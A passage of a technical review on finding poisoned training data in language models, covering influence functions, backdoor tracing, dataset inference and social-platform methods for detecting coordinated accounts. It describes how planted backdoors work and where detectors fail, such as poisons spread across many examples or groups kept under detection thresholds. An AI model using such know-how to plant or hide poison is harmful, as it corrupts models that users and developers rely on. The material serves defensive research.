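Let ℓ(z, θ) be the loss on example z, and let f(θ) measure the behaviour of interest, such as the log-probability of a harmful answer. Removing z changes the parameters by about H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ), where ∇ denotes a gradient. The behaviour therefore changes by about

I(z) = ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ).

The simplest case is a model with one parameter that estimates the average of 100 numbers by minimising half the sum of squared errors. Suppose the average is 0 and one of the numbers is 5. The gradient for that number is −5 and the Hessian is 100, so the predicted change in the estimate from removing it is −5/100, or −0.05. The actual change is −5/99, or about −0.0505.

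The main obstacle to computing influence functions for a language model is the Hessian, which would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 7 billion parameters. Some methods approximate it with smaller matrices. Others leave it out and compare gradients directly, assuming that an example is responsible for a behaviour if training on the example would move the parameters in the same direction as training on the behaviour.

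All these methods need a definition of f. To define it, the developer must have seen the bad behaviour or have a trusted validation set on which poison would change the model's performance. The methods can therefore be used to investigate a harmful answer, but not to check a dataset for a suspected backdoor with an unknown trigger, because the developer has no observed behaviour to trace.

### Why single influences can miss a group

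Suppose 250 poisoned examples have planted a behaviour that survives as long as any 50 of them remain. Removing any one of them changes nothing, so each has a true effect of zero, and so does their sum. Removing all 250 ends the behaviour. Measuring each example's influence separately would therefore miss the attack, even if every measurement were perfect.

*Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) describes the behaviour of a model trained on a random subset of the data as a sum of terms. Some terms depend on whether one example is present, and others on whether two or more are present together. Individual influences capture only the terms for single examples. When a behaviour depends on passing a threshold and most of the relevant examples are usually present, the influence of a group can be exponentially larger than the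 sum of its members' influences.

The size of the random subsets strongly affects how often an individual poison matters. If the developer trains many models on random halves of the data, each half will contain about 125 of the 250 poisons. An individual poison matters only when exactly 49 of the others are present, which happens about 3 times in 10²³. With random fifths, each subset contains about 50 poisons, and an individual one matters about 6% of the time. This may explain why Khaddaj and colleagues could measure a heavily poisoned backdoor only after switching from random halves of the data to 30% subsets.

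Using the log-odds of the behaviour as f, instead of its probability, can also help. Saunshi and colleagues show that influences then add up exactly in one model of a threshold. Suppose the log-odds are 0.1 × (k − 50), where k is the number of poisons left. With all 250 present, the log-odds are 20, and the behaviour is almost certain. Removing one poison lowers the probability by about 2 in 10 billion, which is too little to detect. But it lowers the log-odds by 0.1, and 250 such changes add up to the full drop from 20 to −5. A developer should therefore trace the log-odds of a bad answer, even when the model always gives that answer. A real backdoor may not follow such a simple formula.

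Some evidence suggests that adding influences works in practice. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested this on five datasets, including spam, hospital readmissions and handwritten digits. For each dataset, they chose 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the examples. They chose groups that should make the estimate fail, such as examples with similar features or gradients. They removed each group, retrained the model and compared the actual change with the predicted one.

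The predictions ranked the groups well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but were usually smaller than the actual effects. The example with 100 numbers shows one reason. Suppose 20 of them are 5 and the other 80 are −1.25, so the average is still 0. The predicted effect of removing the 20 is 20 × −0.05, or −1, but the actual effect is −1.25. The prediction is too small because the formula uses the curvature of the full dataset, but removing a fifth of the examples also removes a fifth of the curvature.

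A developer could therefore add up the influences of the examples from each website or contributor and investigate the sources with the largest totals. Koh and colleagues did something similar with a dataset of sentence pairs written by crowdworkers. They found that a worker's influence was unrelated to how many examples they had written, so a search for the most prolific contributors could miss the most influential ones.

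However, all of these tests used binary or multiclass logistic regression, where the loss has a single minimum and the formula is most reliable. Koh and colleagues also showed that the good ranking is not guaranteed to hold in general. None of the groups they tested was a backdoor with many more examples than it needed to work.

### Tracing a backdoor from a bad answer

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of tracing a language model's bad answers to its training data. In the backdoor test, 250 of the 5,000 fine-tuning examples (5%) were poisoned, and the trigger worked more than 99% of the time in each of the three fine-tuned models. Each method ranked the training examples by their influence on each bad answer. The table shows the percentage of the top 250 that were poisoned, averaged over the bad answers. A random ranking would score 5%.

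| Method | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 5.8% | 4.8% | 4.2% |
| DataInf | 6.0% | 6.4% | 4.6% |
| TracIn | 6.2% | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| TracIn with layer normalisation | 6.8% | 6.6% | 4.9% |
| RapidIn | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.1% |
| LESS | 7.2% | 7.7% | 4.9% |
| LoGra | 4.5% | 5.4% | 4.7% |
| RepT | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |

The first seven methods use gradients of the model's parameters and did little better than chance, even with an example of the bad behaviour. Li, Zhao and colleagues give several reasons. The effect of one example is spread thinly over billions of parameters. Short answers also have larger gradients than long ones, which can distort the ranking. Apart from the trigger and the changed answer, the poisoned examples closely resembled the clean ones.

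The same methods did better when the poison had a distinctive subject. In another test, 100 of 1,000 examples contained errors about silver or Canada. With Qwen2.5-7B, errors about silver made up 97.5% of the ordinary influence function's top 10 results but only 43% of its top 100, so it could find a few strong examples but not the whole group.

RepT, the team's own method, takes the model's hidden representation at the end of each example's prompt, which summarises what the model has read, including any trigger. It combines this with the gradient that shows how the representation should change to produce the start of the answer. It then ranks the training examples by how similar they are to the bad answer.

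This near-perfect result comes from an easy case for the defender. All the poisoned examples contained the same fixed trigger, and the investigator started from an answer that the trigger had produced. Someone with the prompt behind that answer could probably find the poison by counting how often the prompt's unusual words appear in the dataset. RepT would be more useful if the poisoned examples had nothing so simple in common, but the experiment doesn't include a backdoor like that.

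### Looking for poison before seeing the damage

Jiawei Li (2025), in *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks on Language Models using Influence Function*, aimed to remove the need for prior knowledge. The method measures each training example's influence on a set of test questions, then adds words meant to reverse the questions' meaning and measures it again. An ordinary example's influence should change sign, so the method flags examples with a strong influence that stays the same.

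Li tested this on T5-small with 50,000 fine-tuning examples, 1,000 of them poisoned. The method flagged 653 examples, of which 23 (3.5%) were poisoned. The paper calls this 3.5% the true positive rate, but that rate is the share of poisoned examples that were flagged, which was 2.3%. The false positive rate was about 1.3%. Flagging 653 examples at random would have caught about 13 poisoned ones.

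Li reports that the model recovered after the flagged examples were removed, although 977 poisoned examples remained. The poison had only a small effect, raising the share of positive classifications across 32 tasks from 62.1% to 64.4%, so some of the recovery could be ordinary variation between training runs. The test also relied on knowledge of the attack, because the 100 test questions were those with the highest concentration of trigger words.

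A second test, on a 1.3B model and school mathematics problems, used the first 100 questions in the test set instead. With 1% of the training data poisoned, six of the ten highest-ranked examples were poisoned, as were 15 of the top 100. Removing those 100 examples stopped the planted answers entirely. The dataset has about 7,500 problems, so roughly 60 poisoned examples must have remained. Perhaps the backdoor had barely enough examples to work, so removing a fifth of them was enough to disable it.

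Other detectors start from a trusted set. To find poison in models that write summaries, *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) measured the influence of each training example on 1,000 clean documents. It then checked the most influential examples for signs of particular attacks, such as a summary with the wrong sentiment or a false fact. Detection precision, the share of flagged examples that were actually poisoned, was 85% to 92%. As with BFClass, combining two imperfect signals seems to have helped, but the developer has to know what kinds of damage to check for.

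Thota and Nilizadeh suggest that a developer without clean data could build a validation set from the examples with the least influence. This is risky if the poison is coordinated. If any 50 of 250 poisons are enough for the attack to work, each of the 250 has almost no individual influence, and the developer could include all of them in the validation set.

Long answers are also difficult to trace because most of the words in a harmful answer are harmless and dilute the signal from the rest. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, avoided this by tracing influence from known unsafe training examples instead of from the model's answers. A classifier proposed these examples and people checked them. The team then searched about 41,800 conversations, 97 of them unsafe. With Llama-3-8B, 51 of the 100 highest-ranked conversations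 were unsafe, compared with 46 for Wildguard, the best of the content classifiers. On another dataset with more explicit harm, Wildguard did slightly better, 59 to 57.

These conversations were obviously unsafe, so a content filter could find many of them. The advantage was clearer in a test with 150 gender-biased examples hidden among 10,000 ordinary biography-occupation pairs. The answers were short, and the team could trace influence directly from the model's biased answers. With Llama-3-8B, 61 of the 100 top-ranked examples were biased, compared with 50 for a method that used only the meaning of the text.

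### Following gradients through a million examples

Gradient methods have also had some recent successes. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) studied models that were trained on insecure code and then began to misbehave on subjects unrelated to programming. The training data had 6,000 insecure examples, none of which contained the broader misbehaviour, and the team matched them with 6,000 secure ones. They collected harmful answers from each model and measured how similar each training example's gradient was to the gradients of those answers.

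The reported AUC, the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one, was 0.604 for a Qwen model and 0.865 for a Mistral model (chance is 0.5). These results are closer to the failures in the table than they look. If the scores were normally distributed and 250 of 5,000 examples were poisoned, about 10% of the 250 highest-scoring examples would be poisoned at an AUC of 0.604, and about 39% at 0.865.

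The weaker score would still be useful for testing a whole batch. An AUC of 0.604 corresponds to a shift of about 0.37 standard deviations between the secure and insecure examples' scores. A filter that flagged 1% of the secure examples would catch only about 2.5% of the insecure ones. But the average scores of the two sets of 6,000 would differ by about 20 standard errors if the examples were independent. A developer who received the insecure code as one contributor's batch could therefore detect it easily if they had a comparable secure batch and knew what the harmful behaviour was.

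Reddy and colleagues then applied the method to all 939,343 examples in the Tulu 3 fine-tuning data. They removed the 20% whose gradients were most similar to those of known unsafe answers and trained three small models on the rest. The success rate of an automated attack on the models' safeguards fell from 47.7% to 37% for Qwen, from 38% to 30% for Llama and from 48% to 41% for Olmo. Having a language model read the examples and choose which 20% to remove gave almost no protection, with success rates of 47.3%, 39% and 46%, respectively.

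As far as anyone knows, no attacker had planted anything in Tulu 3. The removed examples included simple programming tasks and arithmetic told as a story, and Reddy and colleagues call their explanations for this only suggestive. The result is good evidence that gradients can reveal harmful effects that content filters miss, but not that they can identify an attack, because the method removed about 188,000 examples and presumably almost none of them were planted.

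### Comparing a model with its earlier version

A developer who has no example of the bad behaviour can still compare the model before and after fine-tuning. Localize-and-Detect compares the models' answers instead of their gradients, and Sun and colleagues also tested whether internal activity would work better. For each of 108 poisoned Llama models, they ranked 141 tasks by how much the model had changed on them. Ranking by next-word predictions put the poisoned task in the top three for 73 models, compared with 25 for hidden states and 29 for the outputs of the final attention layer.

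Internal activity worked much better when the team also had clean fine-tuned models for comparison, ranking the poisoned task in the top three in all 108 cases. But a high rank does not mean that the task is poisoned. When the team trained three clean models on the same tasks as three poisoned ones, the attention signal ranked the task first in all six. It detected that the model had learned the task, whether or not what it learned was malicious. The team also tested whether the model's internal activity was unusual for individual answers with planted content. Across 9,720 answers, the AUC was 0.519, which is close to chance.

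The full method searches the three most changed tasks for recurring phrases. It identified the poisoned task in 56 of the 108 Llama models, including 45 of the 53 that gave the planted content in at least 60% of their answers. It also flagged one of 30 clean models, because "make sure" kept appearing in that model's dialogue summaries.

Narrowing the search first was essential. When Sun and colleagues searched all 141 tasks, they flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and named the right task for only 16 of the 108 poisoned ones. Ordinary fine-tuning also introduces recurring phrases, and with enough tasks to search, one of them usually passes the threshold. Comparing the answers with the original model's was just as important. Without that comparison, the phrase search caught 107 of the 108 poisoned models when given the right task, but raised 96 false alarms in 430 tests on clean models.

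### What the methods cost

The running times are not directly comparable because the teams used different hardware, models and datasets, but they show that running time depends heavily on the approximation used.

| Method | Source | Model and data | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Li, Zhao and colleagues | 7B model, small set of added weights | 20.1 hours |
| LESS | Li, Zhao and colleagues | Same model, added weights / all weights | 0.56 hours / 140 hours |
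| RepT | Li, Zhao and colleagues | Same model, added weights / all weights | 0.37 hours / 0.43 hours |
| Influence with reversed questions | Jiawei Li | T5-small, 50,000 examples | Under 2 hours on one A100 GPU |
| Influence with content checks | Thota and Nilizadeh | Models with 400M parameters | Under 1 hour on one A6000 GPU |
| Gradient similarity | Reddy and colleagues | 0.6B model, 939,343 examples | About 1 hour on eight H100 GPUs |
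| Localize-and-Detect | Sun and colleagues | 8B model, 90 answers to one task | 2.3 minutes on one H100 GPU |

The ordinary influence function ran out of memory on a 70B model and on the fully fine-tuned 7B model. Reddy and colleagues reduced the computation by leaving out the Hessian, using only the last four blocks of the network, and computing gradients with a small model instead of the ones they later trained. If each document took as long as one of their examples, processing 155 million documents would take about 1,300 GPU-hours, which a large developer could easily afford.

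Computing gradients with the full model would take far more compute, about as much as training on every document once more. Jiawei Li describes a shortcut that Anthropic has used for large models: first narrow the corpus to documents that share words with the behaviour under investigation. This makes the search feasible, but it would discard poison that has the same effect in different words before its influence was measured.

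## Dataset inference, which tests a whole set when single examples say almost nothing

An investigator who suspects a particular contributor may first need to know whether the model trained on that contributor's text. A developer with good records can look this up, but an outside auditor or a company that fine-tuned somebody else's model has to infer it from how the model responds to the text.

Membership inference means deciding whether a given example was in a model's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained a second model to distinguish a classifier's predictions on its training data from its predictions on other inputs. Tests for language models are often simpler. Training lowers a model's loss on the training text, so an unusually low perplexity suggests that the model was trained on that text. But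 a model can also predict a cliché that wasn't in its training data, so a variant called Min-K% uses only the least predictable tokens.

### Why one example reveals so little

A language model is typically trained on each document about once, among trillions of tokens, so no single document leaves much of a trace. Near-duplicates also make it harder to tell whether a particular document was in the training data, because the model may have been trained on the same news story from another site. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites both reasons to explain an earlier finding that membership tests did barely better than chance on the Pythia models. Researchers often use these open models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, for such tests because their training corpus, the Pile, is public.

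A more powerful test compares the model with many reference models, but it requires training all of them. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran this test on models with up to 1 billion parameters. It beat chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

Some simpler tests had seemed to do about as well, and Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) examined why in *LLM Dataset Inference*. Min-K% had an AUC of nearly 0.7 when the members were older Wikipedia articles and the non-members were articles written after the model's training data was collected. The AUC was close to 0.5 on the Pile's own training and validation splits of Wikipedia, which date from the same period. When the team replaced the older articles with validation text, which the models had never trained on, the AUC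 was again 0.7, so Min-K% had been detecting the age of the text.

### Adding up a weak signal

Suppose members score 0.1 standard deviations higher than non-members on average. A random member then outscores a random non-member only 53% of the time, so a verdict on one example is barely more reliable than a coin flip. But if an auditor compares 5,000 members with 5,000 held-out examples, the difference in averages has a standard error of √(1/5,000 + 1/5,000), or 0.02 standard deviations, which gives an expected z-score of 5. As with suspicion scores, dilution weakens the result. If the developer used only 500 of the 5,000 suspect examples, the expected z-score falls to 0.5.

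Dataset inference pools weak evidence from many examples to test whether a model was trained on a given set. Maini, Yaghini and Papernot proposed it in *Dataset Inference* (2021) as a way to prove that someone had stolen an image classifier or its training data. They first analysed a simple linear classifier whose inputs include D dimensions of pure noise. Training pushes the classifier's decision boundary away from each training example, so these examples lie slightly further from it than examples the model wasn't trained on. With m training examples, the gap is about √(D/m) standard deviations.

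For 50,000 examples and 900 noise dimensions, the gap is about 0.13 standard deviations. Membership inference is then right 52.6% of the time, while the pooled test is almost never wrong. As the number of examples m grows, the accuracy of membership inference approaches 50%. The pooled test works as well as before, because the gap and the noise in the average over all m examples both shrink in proportion to 1/√m.

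This works only if the auditor tests the whole training set, but one contributor's batch is usually a small part of it. In the same linear model, comparing 250 training examples with 250 held-out ones gives an expected z-score of about 1.5 if the training set has 50,000 examples, and 0.15 if it has 5 million.

In experiments with real image classifiers, the team estimated each image's distance from the decision boundary by adding noise until the classifier changed its answer. They could show theft with more than 99% confidence by revealing as few as 50 private images. However, image classifiers usually train on the same data many times, so that data leaves a stronger signal than a page a language model trains on only once.

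### The test for language models

To adapt the method, Maini, Jia and colleagues start with a suspect set and a held-out set, which must contain the same kind of text but nothing the model could have trained on. An author might supply published chapters and unpublished drafts. The auditor splits both sets in half and proceeds as follows:

1. For every text in the first halves, compute 52 features from the model's responses. These include perplexity, Min-K%, the change in perplexity when the text contains typos or synonyms, and comparisons with other models.
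2. Fit a linear regression that learns how to weight the features to separate suspect texts from held-out ones. The weights have to be learned afresh for each dataset because no single feature works on every kind of text.
3. Score the second halves with these weights, and use a t-test to check whether the suspect texts look more like training data on average.

Using new texts in the last step matters because 52 features can always separate the texts they were fitted to, at least a little.

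With 1,000 examples from each side, the test detected the training data in all 20 subsets of the Pile, at a threshold of p < 0.1. Many p-values were around 10⁻³⁰, and about 100 examples were enough for more than half the subsets. The signal was stronger in larger models and when the training data contained duplicates.

The team found no false positives when it compared two halves of the validation data. Both halves came from the same pool, though, so this control could not have revealed false positives caused by differences between the held-out text and the suspect text.

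The test also requires the probability the model assigns to each token, which many commercial services don't reveal. Two later methods use only the model's output text. The method in *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) works if the developer used at least half of the suspect set. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning the model on part of the suspect set and measuring how much its output changes on the rest. The change is larger if the model has trained on the set before, but judging what counts as large still requires a comparison set.

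### When the held-out text is different

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, argue that no such test can support an accusation, because nobody can establish its false positive rate, the probability that it would flag a model trained without the suspect data. Measuring that rate would mean retraining the model without that data, which an outsider can't do. Held-out text is a substitute, but they give several reasons to distrust it, including that newer articles mention newer events and that drafts are less polished than finished work.

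Even comparing a published text with a perfectly matched draft can mislead. Suppose J. K. Rowling had chosen the name "Harry Potter" over "Leo Osborne" at random. A model trained on none of the books would still assign the published version a higher probability than the draft, because so many other web pages mention Harry Potter.

Even a small mismatch between the suspect set and the held-out set can cause a false positive. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, collected 1,400 posts by one blogger, shuffled them, and fine-tuned a model on 450. They then ran dataset inference on posts not used in training, with other unused posts as the held-out set. The test wrongly identified the suspect posts as training data, with p-values of 0.002 or lower. A classifier using only the text could barely tell the two groups apart, with an AUC of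 52% to 59%, so a check for visible differences would have given little warning.

Zhao and colleagues attribute this to differences in topic between posts. Dependence between extracts probably made it worse, because the team took 5 to 25 extracts from each post and the t-test treats every extract as independent. With 25 extracts per post and a correlation of 0.1 between scores from the same post, the real standard error would be about 1.8 times the one used in the test.

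Their solution is to generate the held-out text. The auditor cuts the suspect documents into short snippets and trains a generator on some of them. The generator writes new endings for the others, and the auditor compares these with the real endings. Since generated text differs from real text anyway, the auditor trains two classifiers to tell them apart. One uses only the text, while the other also uses the suspect model's responses. If the second does significantly better, the suspect model was probably trained on the real endings.

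This corrected the error on the blog, with a p-value of 0.01 for posts used in training and 0.13 for unused ones. It also correctly classified the training and unused text in 16 subsets of the Pile at a threshold of 0.05. However, four of the 16 unused sets had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, so the 2024 paper's threshold of 0.1 would have produced four false positives.

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested these methods under more realistic conditions. It ran 335 audits on 25 models, including medical and Polish ones, and only 201 (60%) gave the right answer. On samples of 2,000 documents from the Pile, dataset inference with real held-out text was right in 28 of 32 audits. But it was wrong in all six audits of the open model OLMo 2 that used the test questions of two benchmarks, MMLU and DROP, as held-out text. Each time, dataset inference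 falsely reported that the model had trained on the benchmarks' other questions, probably because the two sets of questions differed in difficulty or style.

Audits that used synthetic held-out text did worse on the Pile samples. They were correct in 12 of 32 cases, while a method that never flagged anything would have got 16. A generator trained on 2,000 documents wrote endings that were easy to recognise as synthetic. With a generator trained on nearly all of each subset, the score rose to 23. A suspected contributor's batch is likely to be small, so an investigator would often have too little text to train a good generator.

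*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) is the most careful recent reply. It scores whole documents instead of extracts, so 25 extracts from one post don't count as 25 independent pieces of evidence. A document's p-value depends on how many known non-members score at least as high. The method tests the whole collection and also lists suspect documents, limiting the expected share of wrongly listed documents to a chosen level, such as 10%.

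These guarantees assume that unused suspect documents and the comparison documents are statistically interchangeable. If they are not quite, each error bound rises by at most δ, which measures how far the joint distribution of all the scores is from one that meets the assumption. As with a slightly wrong clean average, a small mismatch matters more in a larger sample. With 5,000 documents on each side, a mismatch of 0.1 standard deviations would make δ at least 0.95, and the bounds would be useless.

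The objection therefore holds for most held-out sets that an outsider could assemble after training. It is much weaker if someone randomly chose which documents to hold back before training and the test accounts for dependence between extracts.

### Evidence from the order of the examples

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, avoid held-out text altogether. Many datasets are lists whose order has no meaning. A model that never saw the list has no reason to prefer the published order, but one that trained on the file may have memorised it. The auditor measures the probability of the list in its published order and in many random orders. If b of n shuffled versions are more probable than the original, the p-value is

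(b + 1) / (n + 1).

With 100 shuffles, the p-value can't go below about 0.01. A second version of the test therefore splits the list into blocks, compares each block's original order with the average of its shuffled orders, and combines the differences in a t-test.

The team trained a 1.4B model on about 20 billion tokens that included ten test sets, most with around 1,000 examples. The second version of the test gave p-values of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or lower for every test set that appeared at least ten times in the corpus. It did not detect the three that appeared once, which had p-values from 0.16 to 0.48. Detection became reliable at around four copies.

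This test has limited use for poisoned data. It needs the batch to appear in the corpus as one file, in its original order and preferably several times. Deduplication would usually leave one copy, and scattering the examples through the corpus would destroy the order.

### Signals planted by the data's owner

A data owner can prepare for a test by adding a random signal before releasing the data. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a news site attaches a random nine-digit number to each article. The site can later test a model by comparing its loss on the real number with its loss on other numbers the site could have chosen. If the model never saw the real number, its rank among N possible numbers is random, so the probability that it has one of the k lowest losses is at most k/N. This gives an exact limit on the false positive rate without assumptions about how the model works. The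 number must be meaningless so that nobody quotes it elsewhere.

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau et al., 2026) reported a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁵ for a planted signal that made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. A p-value that small rules out chance, but the developer might have got the planted text from someone who had copied it.

A platform that collects text from many contributors could add a different random number to each contributor's batch and later test which batches a customer had trained a model on. The platform would have to add the numbers before training, and the customer's filters might remove them.

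### What a poisoning investigation could learn

These tests could help establish that a model was trained on a suspected contributor's batch. This would be useful if, for example, a data vendor discovered that a contributor had submitted poisoned examples and wanted to know which customers' models had trained on them.

A positive result is evidence that the model trained on the batch, not that the batch did any harm. The result would be much the same if the 5,000 examples were honest, or if they were poisoned but the poison had failed. To connect the batch to a behaviour, the investigator would need influence estimates or a comparison with a model trained without the batch. The investigator must also already have the suspect examples, so dataset inference can't find poison that nobody has identified.

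Negative results are even less informative when the batch is small. If the average scores of poisoned and held-out documents differ by 0.1 standard deviations, comparing 250 of each gives an expected z-score of only 1.1. At a 5% false positive rate, the test would miss the batch about 70% of the time, even if the model had trained on every document in it.

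## How social platforms find coordinated accounts, and what they miss

Dataset inference needs a suspect batch to test, so an investigator first has to identify which contributors belong together. Social platforms have worked on this problem for years, because people use groups of accounts to sell likes, inflate follower counts and pose as crowds of voters. A platform also has much better evidence than someone who can only query a trained model, because it can see what each account did, when, and from which machine.

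### From posts to behaviour

*The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting* (François and douek, 2021) traces the practice of judging behaviour instead of content back to early efforts against spam. But before the 2016 US presidential election, platforms generally had no clear policy against political influence operations and no team to stop them. That changed when it emerged that the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, had used fake accounts on several platforms to influence the election.

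Weedon, Nuland and Stamos (2017), in *Information Operations and Facebook*, described how Facebook first responded to "false amplifiers", fake accounts aimed at manipulating public opinion. The company looked for warning signs in what accounts did, such as repeated posts of the same content or odd changes in posting volume, without assessing what they wrote. People working together ran most of the false amplifiers it saw in political operations, so software that only detects automated accounts would have missed them.

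On July 31, 2018, *Removing Bad Actors on Facebook* (Gleicher, 2018) announced that Facebook had removed eight Pages, 17 profiles and seven Instagram accounts that violated its "ban on coordinated inauthentic behavior". *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (Gleicher, 2019) describes this behavior as groups working together to deceive others about who they are and what they are doing. Most of what such campaigns post isn't provably false, and Facebook would allow it from sincere users. The posts are therefore much like a pointwise undetectable dataset, since each one passes inspection on its own and the deception is in who is posting them.

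The term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" has never had a very precise definition. By the time of Facebook's *December 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021), it covered only efforts to manipulate public debate "where fake accounts are central to the operation". That would exclude a group of real people who secretly take instructions from one organiser. Here the term includes such groups, and means accounts that act together while hiding either their coordination or who runs them. According to CJR's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* (2021), Facebook had reported more than 150 campaigns in over 50 countries by May 2021.

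### Building a network of similar accounts

Researchers outside the platforms have to work from public data. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general method that includes several earlier ones as special cases:

1. Choose a trace that independent users are unlikely to have in common, such as links, images, posting times or past usernames. Drop accounts with too little activity to judge.
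2. Connect each account to its traces, and give popular traces less weight.
3. Connect each pair of accounts according to how similar their traces are, and keep only the strongest ties.
4. Find clusters of connected accounts and inspect them by hand.

Suppose a million accounts each post 20 different links, chosen at random from 10,000 equally popular ones. Two accounts will have 20 × 20 / 10,000, or 0.04, links in common on average, and the probability that they share eight or more is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so the expected number of pairs with that much overlap is about 0.000003. An overlap of eight would therefore be overwhelming evidence that two accounts aren't independent, whereas about 140 pairs would share five or more links by chance.

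In practice, some links are more popular than others. Suppose instead that 50 of the 10,000 links are very popular, and each account takes ten of its links from those 50 and ten from the rest. The average overlap rises to about 2, and the probability of eight or more rises to about 5 in a million. With a million accounts, about 2.3 million innocent pairs would now pass the same test, enough to join most of the accounts into a single cluster.

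A standard way to discount popular links is to weight each link by log(N/a), where N is the number of accounts and a is the number that posted the link. In this example, each popular link gets a weight of 1.6 and each of the others 6.9. The similarity of two accounts is then the cosine of the angle between their lists of weights, which is 0 if they have nothing in common and 1 if they match completely. Two accounts that share eight obscure links score 0.76. Two that share eight popular ones score 0.04, which is less than they would score for sharing a single obscure link.

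Pacheco and colleagues tried the method on five sets of Twitter data. The most convincing traces had hardly any innocent explanation. One cluster of six accounts had passed seven usernames among themselves, some supporting Donald Trump and some opposing him, apparently to collect political donations from both sides. In tweets about the 2019 Hong Kong protests, 315 of 2,945 accounts fell into three clusters that posted the same images. One cluster supported the protesters and two opposed them.

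For retweets and posting times, Pacheco and colleagues kept the most similar 0.5% of account pairs. A cutoff like this always keeps some pairs, even if nobody is coordinating. When they checked samples by hand, they found that precision, the share of clustered accounts that were really coordinated, depended heavily on which trace they used. They suggest replacing the cutoff with a statistical test that shuffles the connections between accounts and traces many times to learn how much similarity arises by chance.

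In two of the three datasets where the team could check, bot-detection software gave most of the coordinated accounts low scores, meaning they didn't look automated. A detector that judges accounts one at a time would presumably have missed them.

### Likes that arrive together

Facebook was already running a detector of this kind against commercial fraud. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) is based on how sellers of Page likes operate. Each account can like a Page only once, so a seller needs many accounts. Accounts are hard to get, so the seller has to reuse them for many customers.

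CopyCatch searches for groups of at least n accounts that liked the same m Pages, with the group's likes for each Page falling within a short window. The windows for different Pages can be months apart, so someone selling likes can't evade the search just by waiting between customers. A looser version allows each account to miss a few of the Pages.

The real settings are secret, but the paper gives an example with n = 20, m = 5 and a window of one week. A seller with 1,000 accounts who serves customers one after another could give the first four Pages 1,000 likes each. Every later Page could get only 19 likes in a week, because a 20th would make the group large enough to detect. For 100 Pages, that comes to 5,824 immediate likes instead of 100,000. A limit on single accounts could not be nearly as strict, because ordinary users often like several Pages in a week.

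Testing this on real data was difficult because, as Beutel and colleagues point out, nobody knows for certain whether a given like is honest. They investigated 22 randomly chosen clusters and found that all of them came from deceitful methods. Only five involved fake accounts, while the other 17 came from malicious browser extensions, other malware, stolen passwords or tricks played on users. Many of the accounts therefore presumably belonged to real people who also used them normally.

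To estimate what CopyCatch missed, the team ran it 20 times from random starting points. After the eleventh run, only about 13% of the accounts it caught were new, which suggests that it had found most of the groups that fit its definition, though this test can't measure how much other fraud it missed. In artificial data with planted attacks, a single run caught nearly all of the accounts in large attacks, with no false positives, but attacks exactly at the minimum size were hard to spot.

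### Two million accounts in a month

Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, extended the idea to actions that an account can repeat, such as logging in. Their system, SynchroTrap, is based on the assumption that attackers have a limited number of machines and must meet customers' deadlines. The accounts they control therefore tend to act on the same target, or from the same IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), at about the same time.

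SynchroTrap counts two actions as matching if they involve the same target or address and occur within a set time of each other, such as an hour. It measures the similarity of two accounts by the Jaccard index of their actions, as in MinHash, but with matched actions in place of shared n-grams. It then connects accounts whose similarity exceeds a threshold and reports the resulting clusters. The table shows what it found on Facebook and Instagram in August 2013. Facebook's security team estimated the precision by inspecting random samples.

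| Activity | Campaigns | Accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page likes | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% |
| Instagram follows | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% |
| App installations | 74 | 164,000 | 100% |
| Photo uploads | 29 | 120,000 | 100% |
| Logins | 321 | 564,000 | 100% |

If the samples were representative, about 7,300 of the accounts flagged for Page likes were innocent. Facebook had more than 600 million daily users, so the false positive rate was roughly one in 80,000. A rate that low would be hard to achieve with a filter that checks documents one at a time.

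Facebook's older systems, which looked mainly for abrupt changes in an account's activity, had missed between 76% and 98% of the accounts that SynchroTrap flagged for likes, follows and logins. This is some of the best evidence from a real platform that comparing accounts can reveal things that are missed when each account is judged separately. But Cao and colleagues could not publish how many accounts the older systems had caught, so the comparison doesn't show how many SynchroTrap missed.

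SynchroTrap is so precise partly because it discards clusters smaller than 200 accounts. It uses this cutoff because the security team found that almost every account in larger clusters was malicious. The cutoff suits a platform concerned mainly with mass fraud, but it would work badly for training data. Souly and colleagues planted a simple backdoor with 250 documents, which 50 accounts could post in an afternoon.

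### Hiding behind ordinary activity

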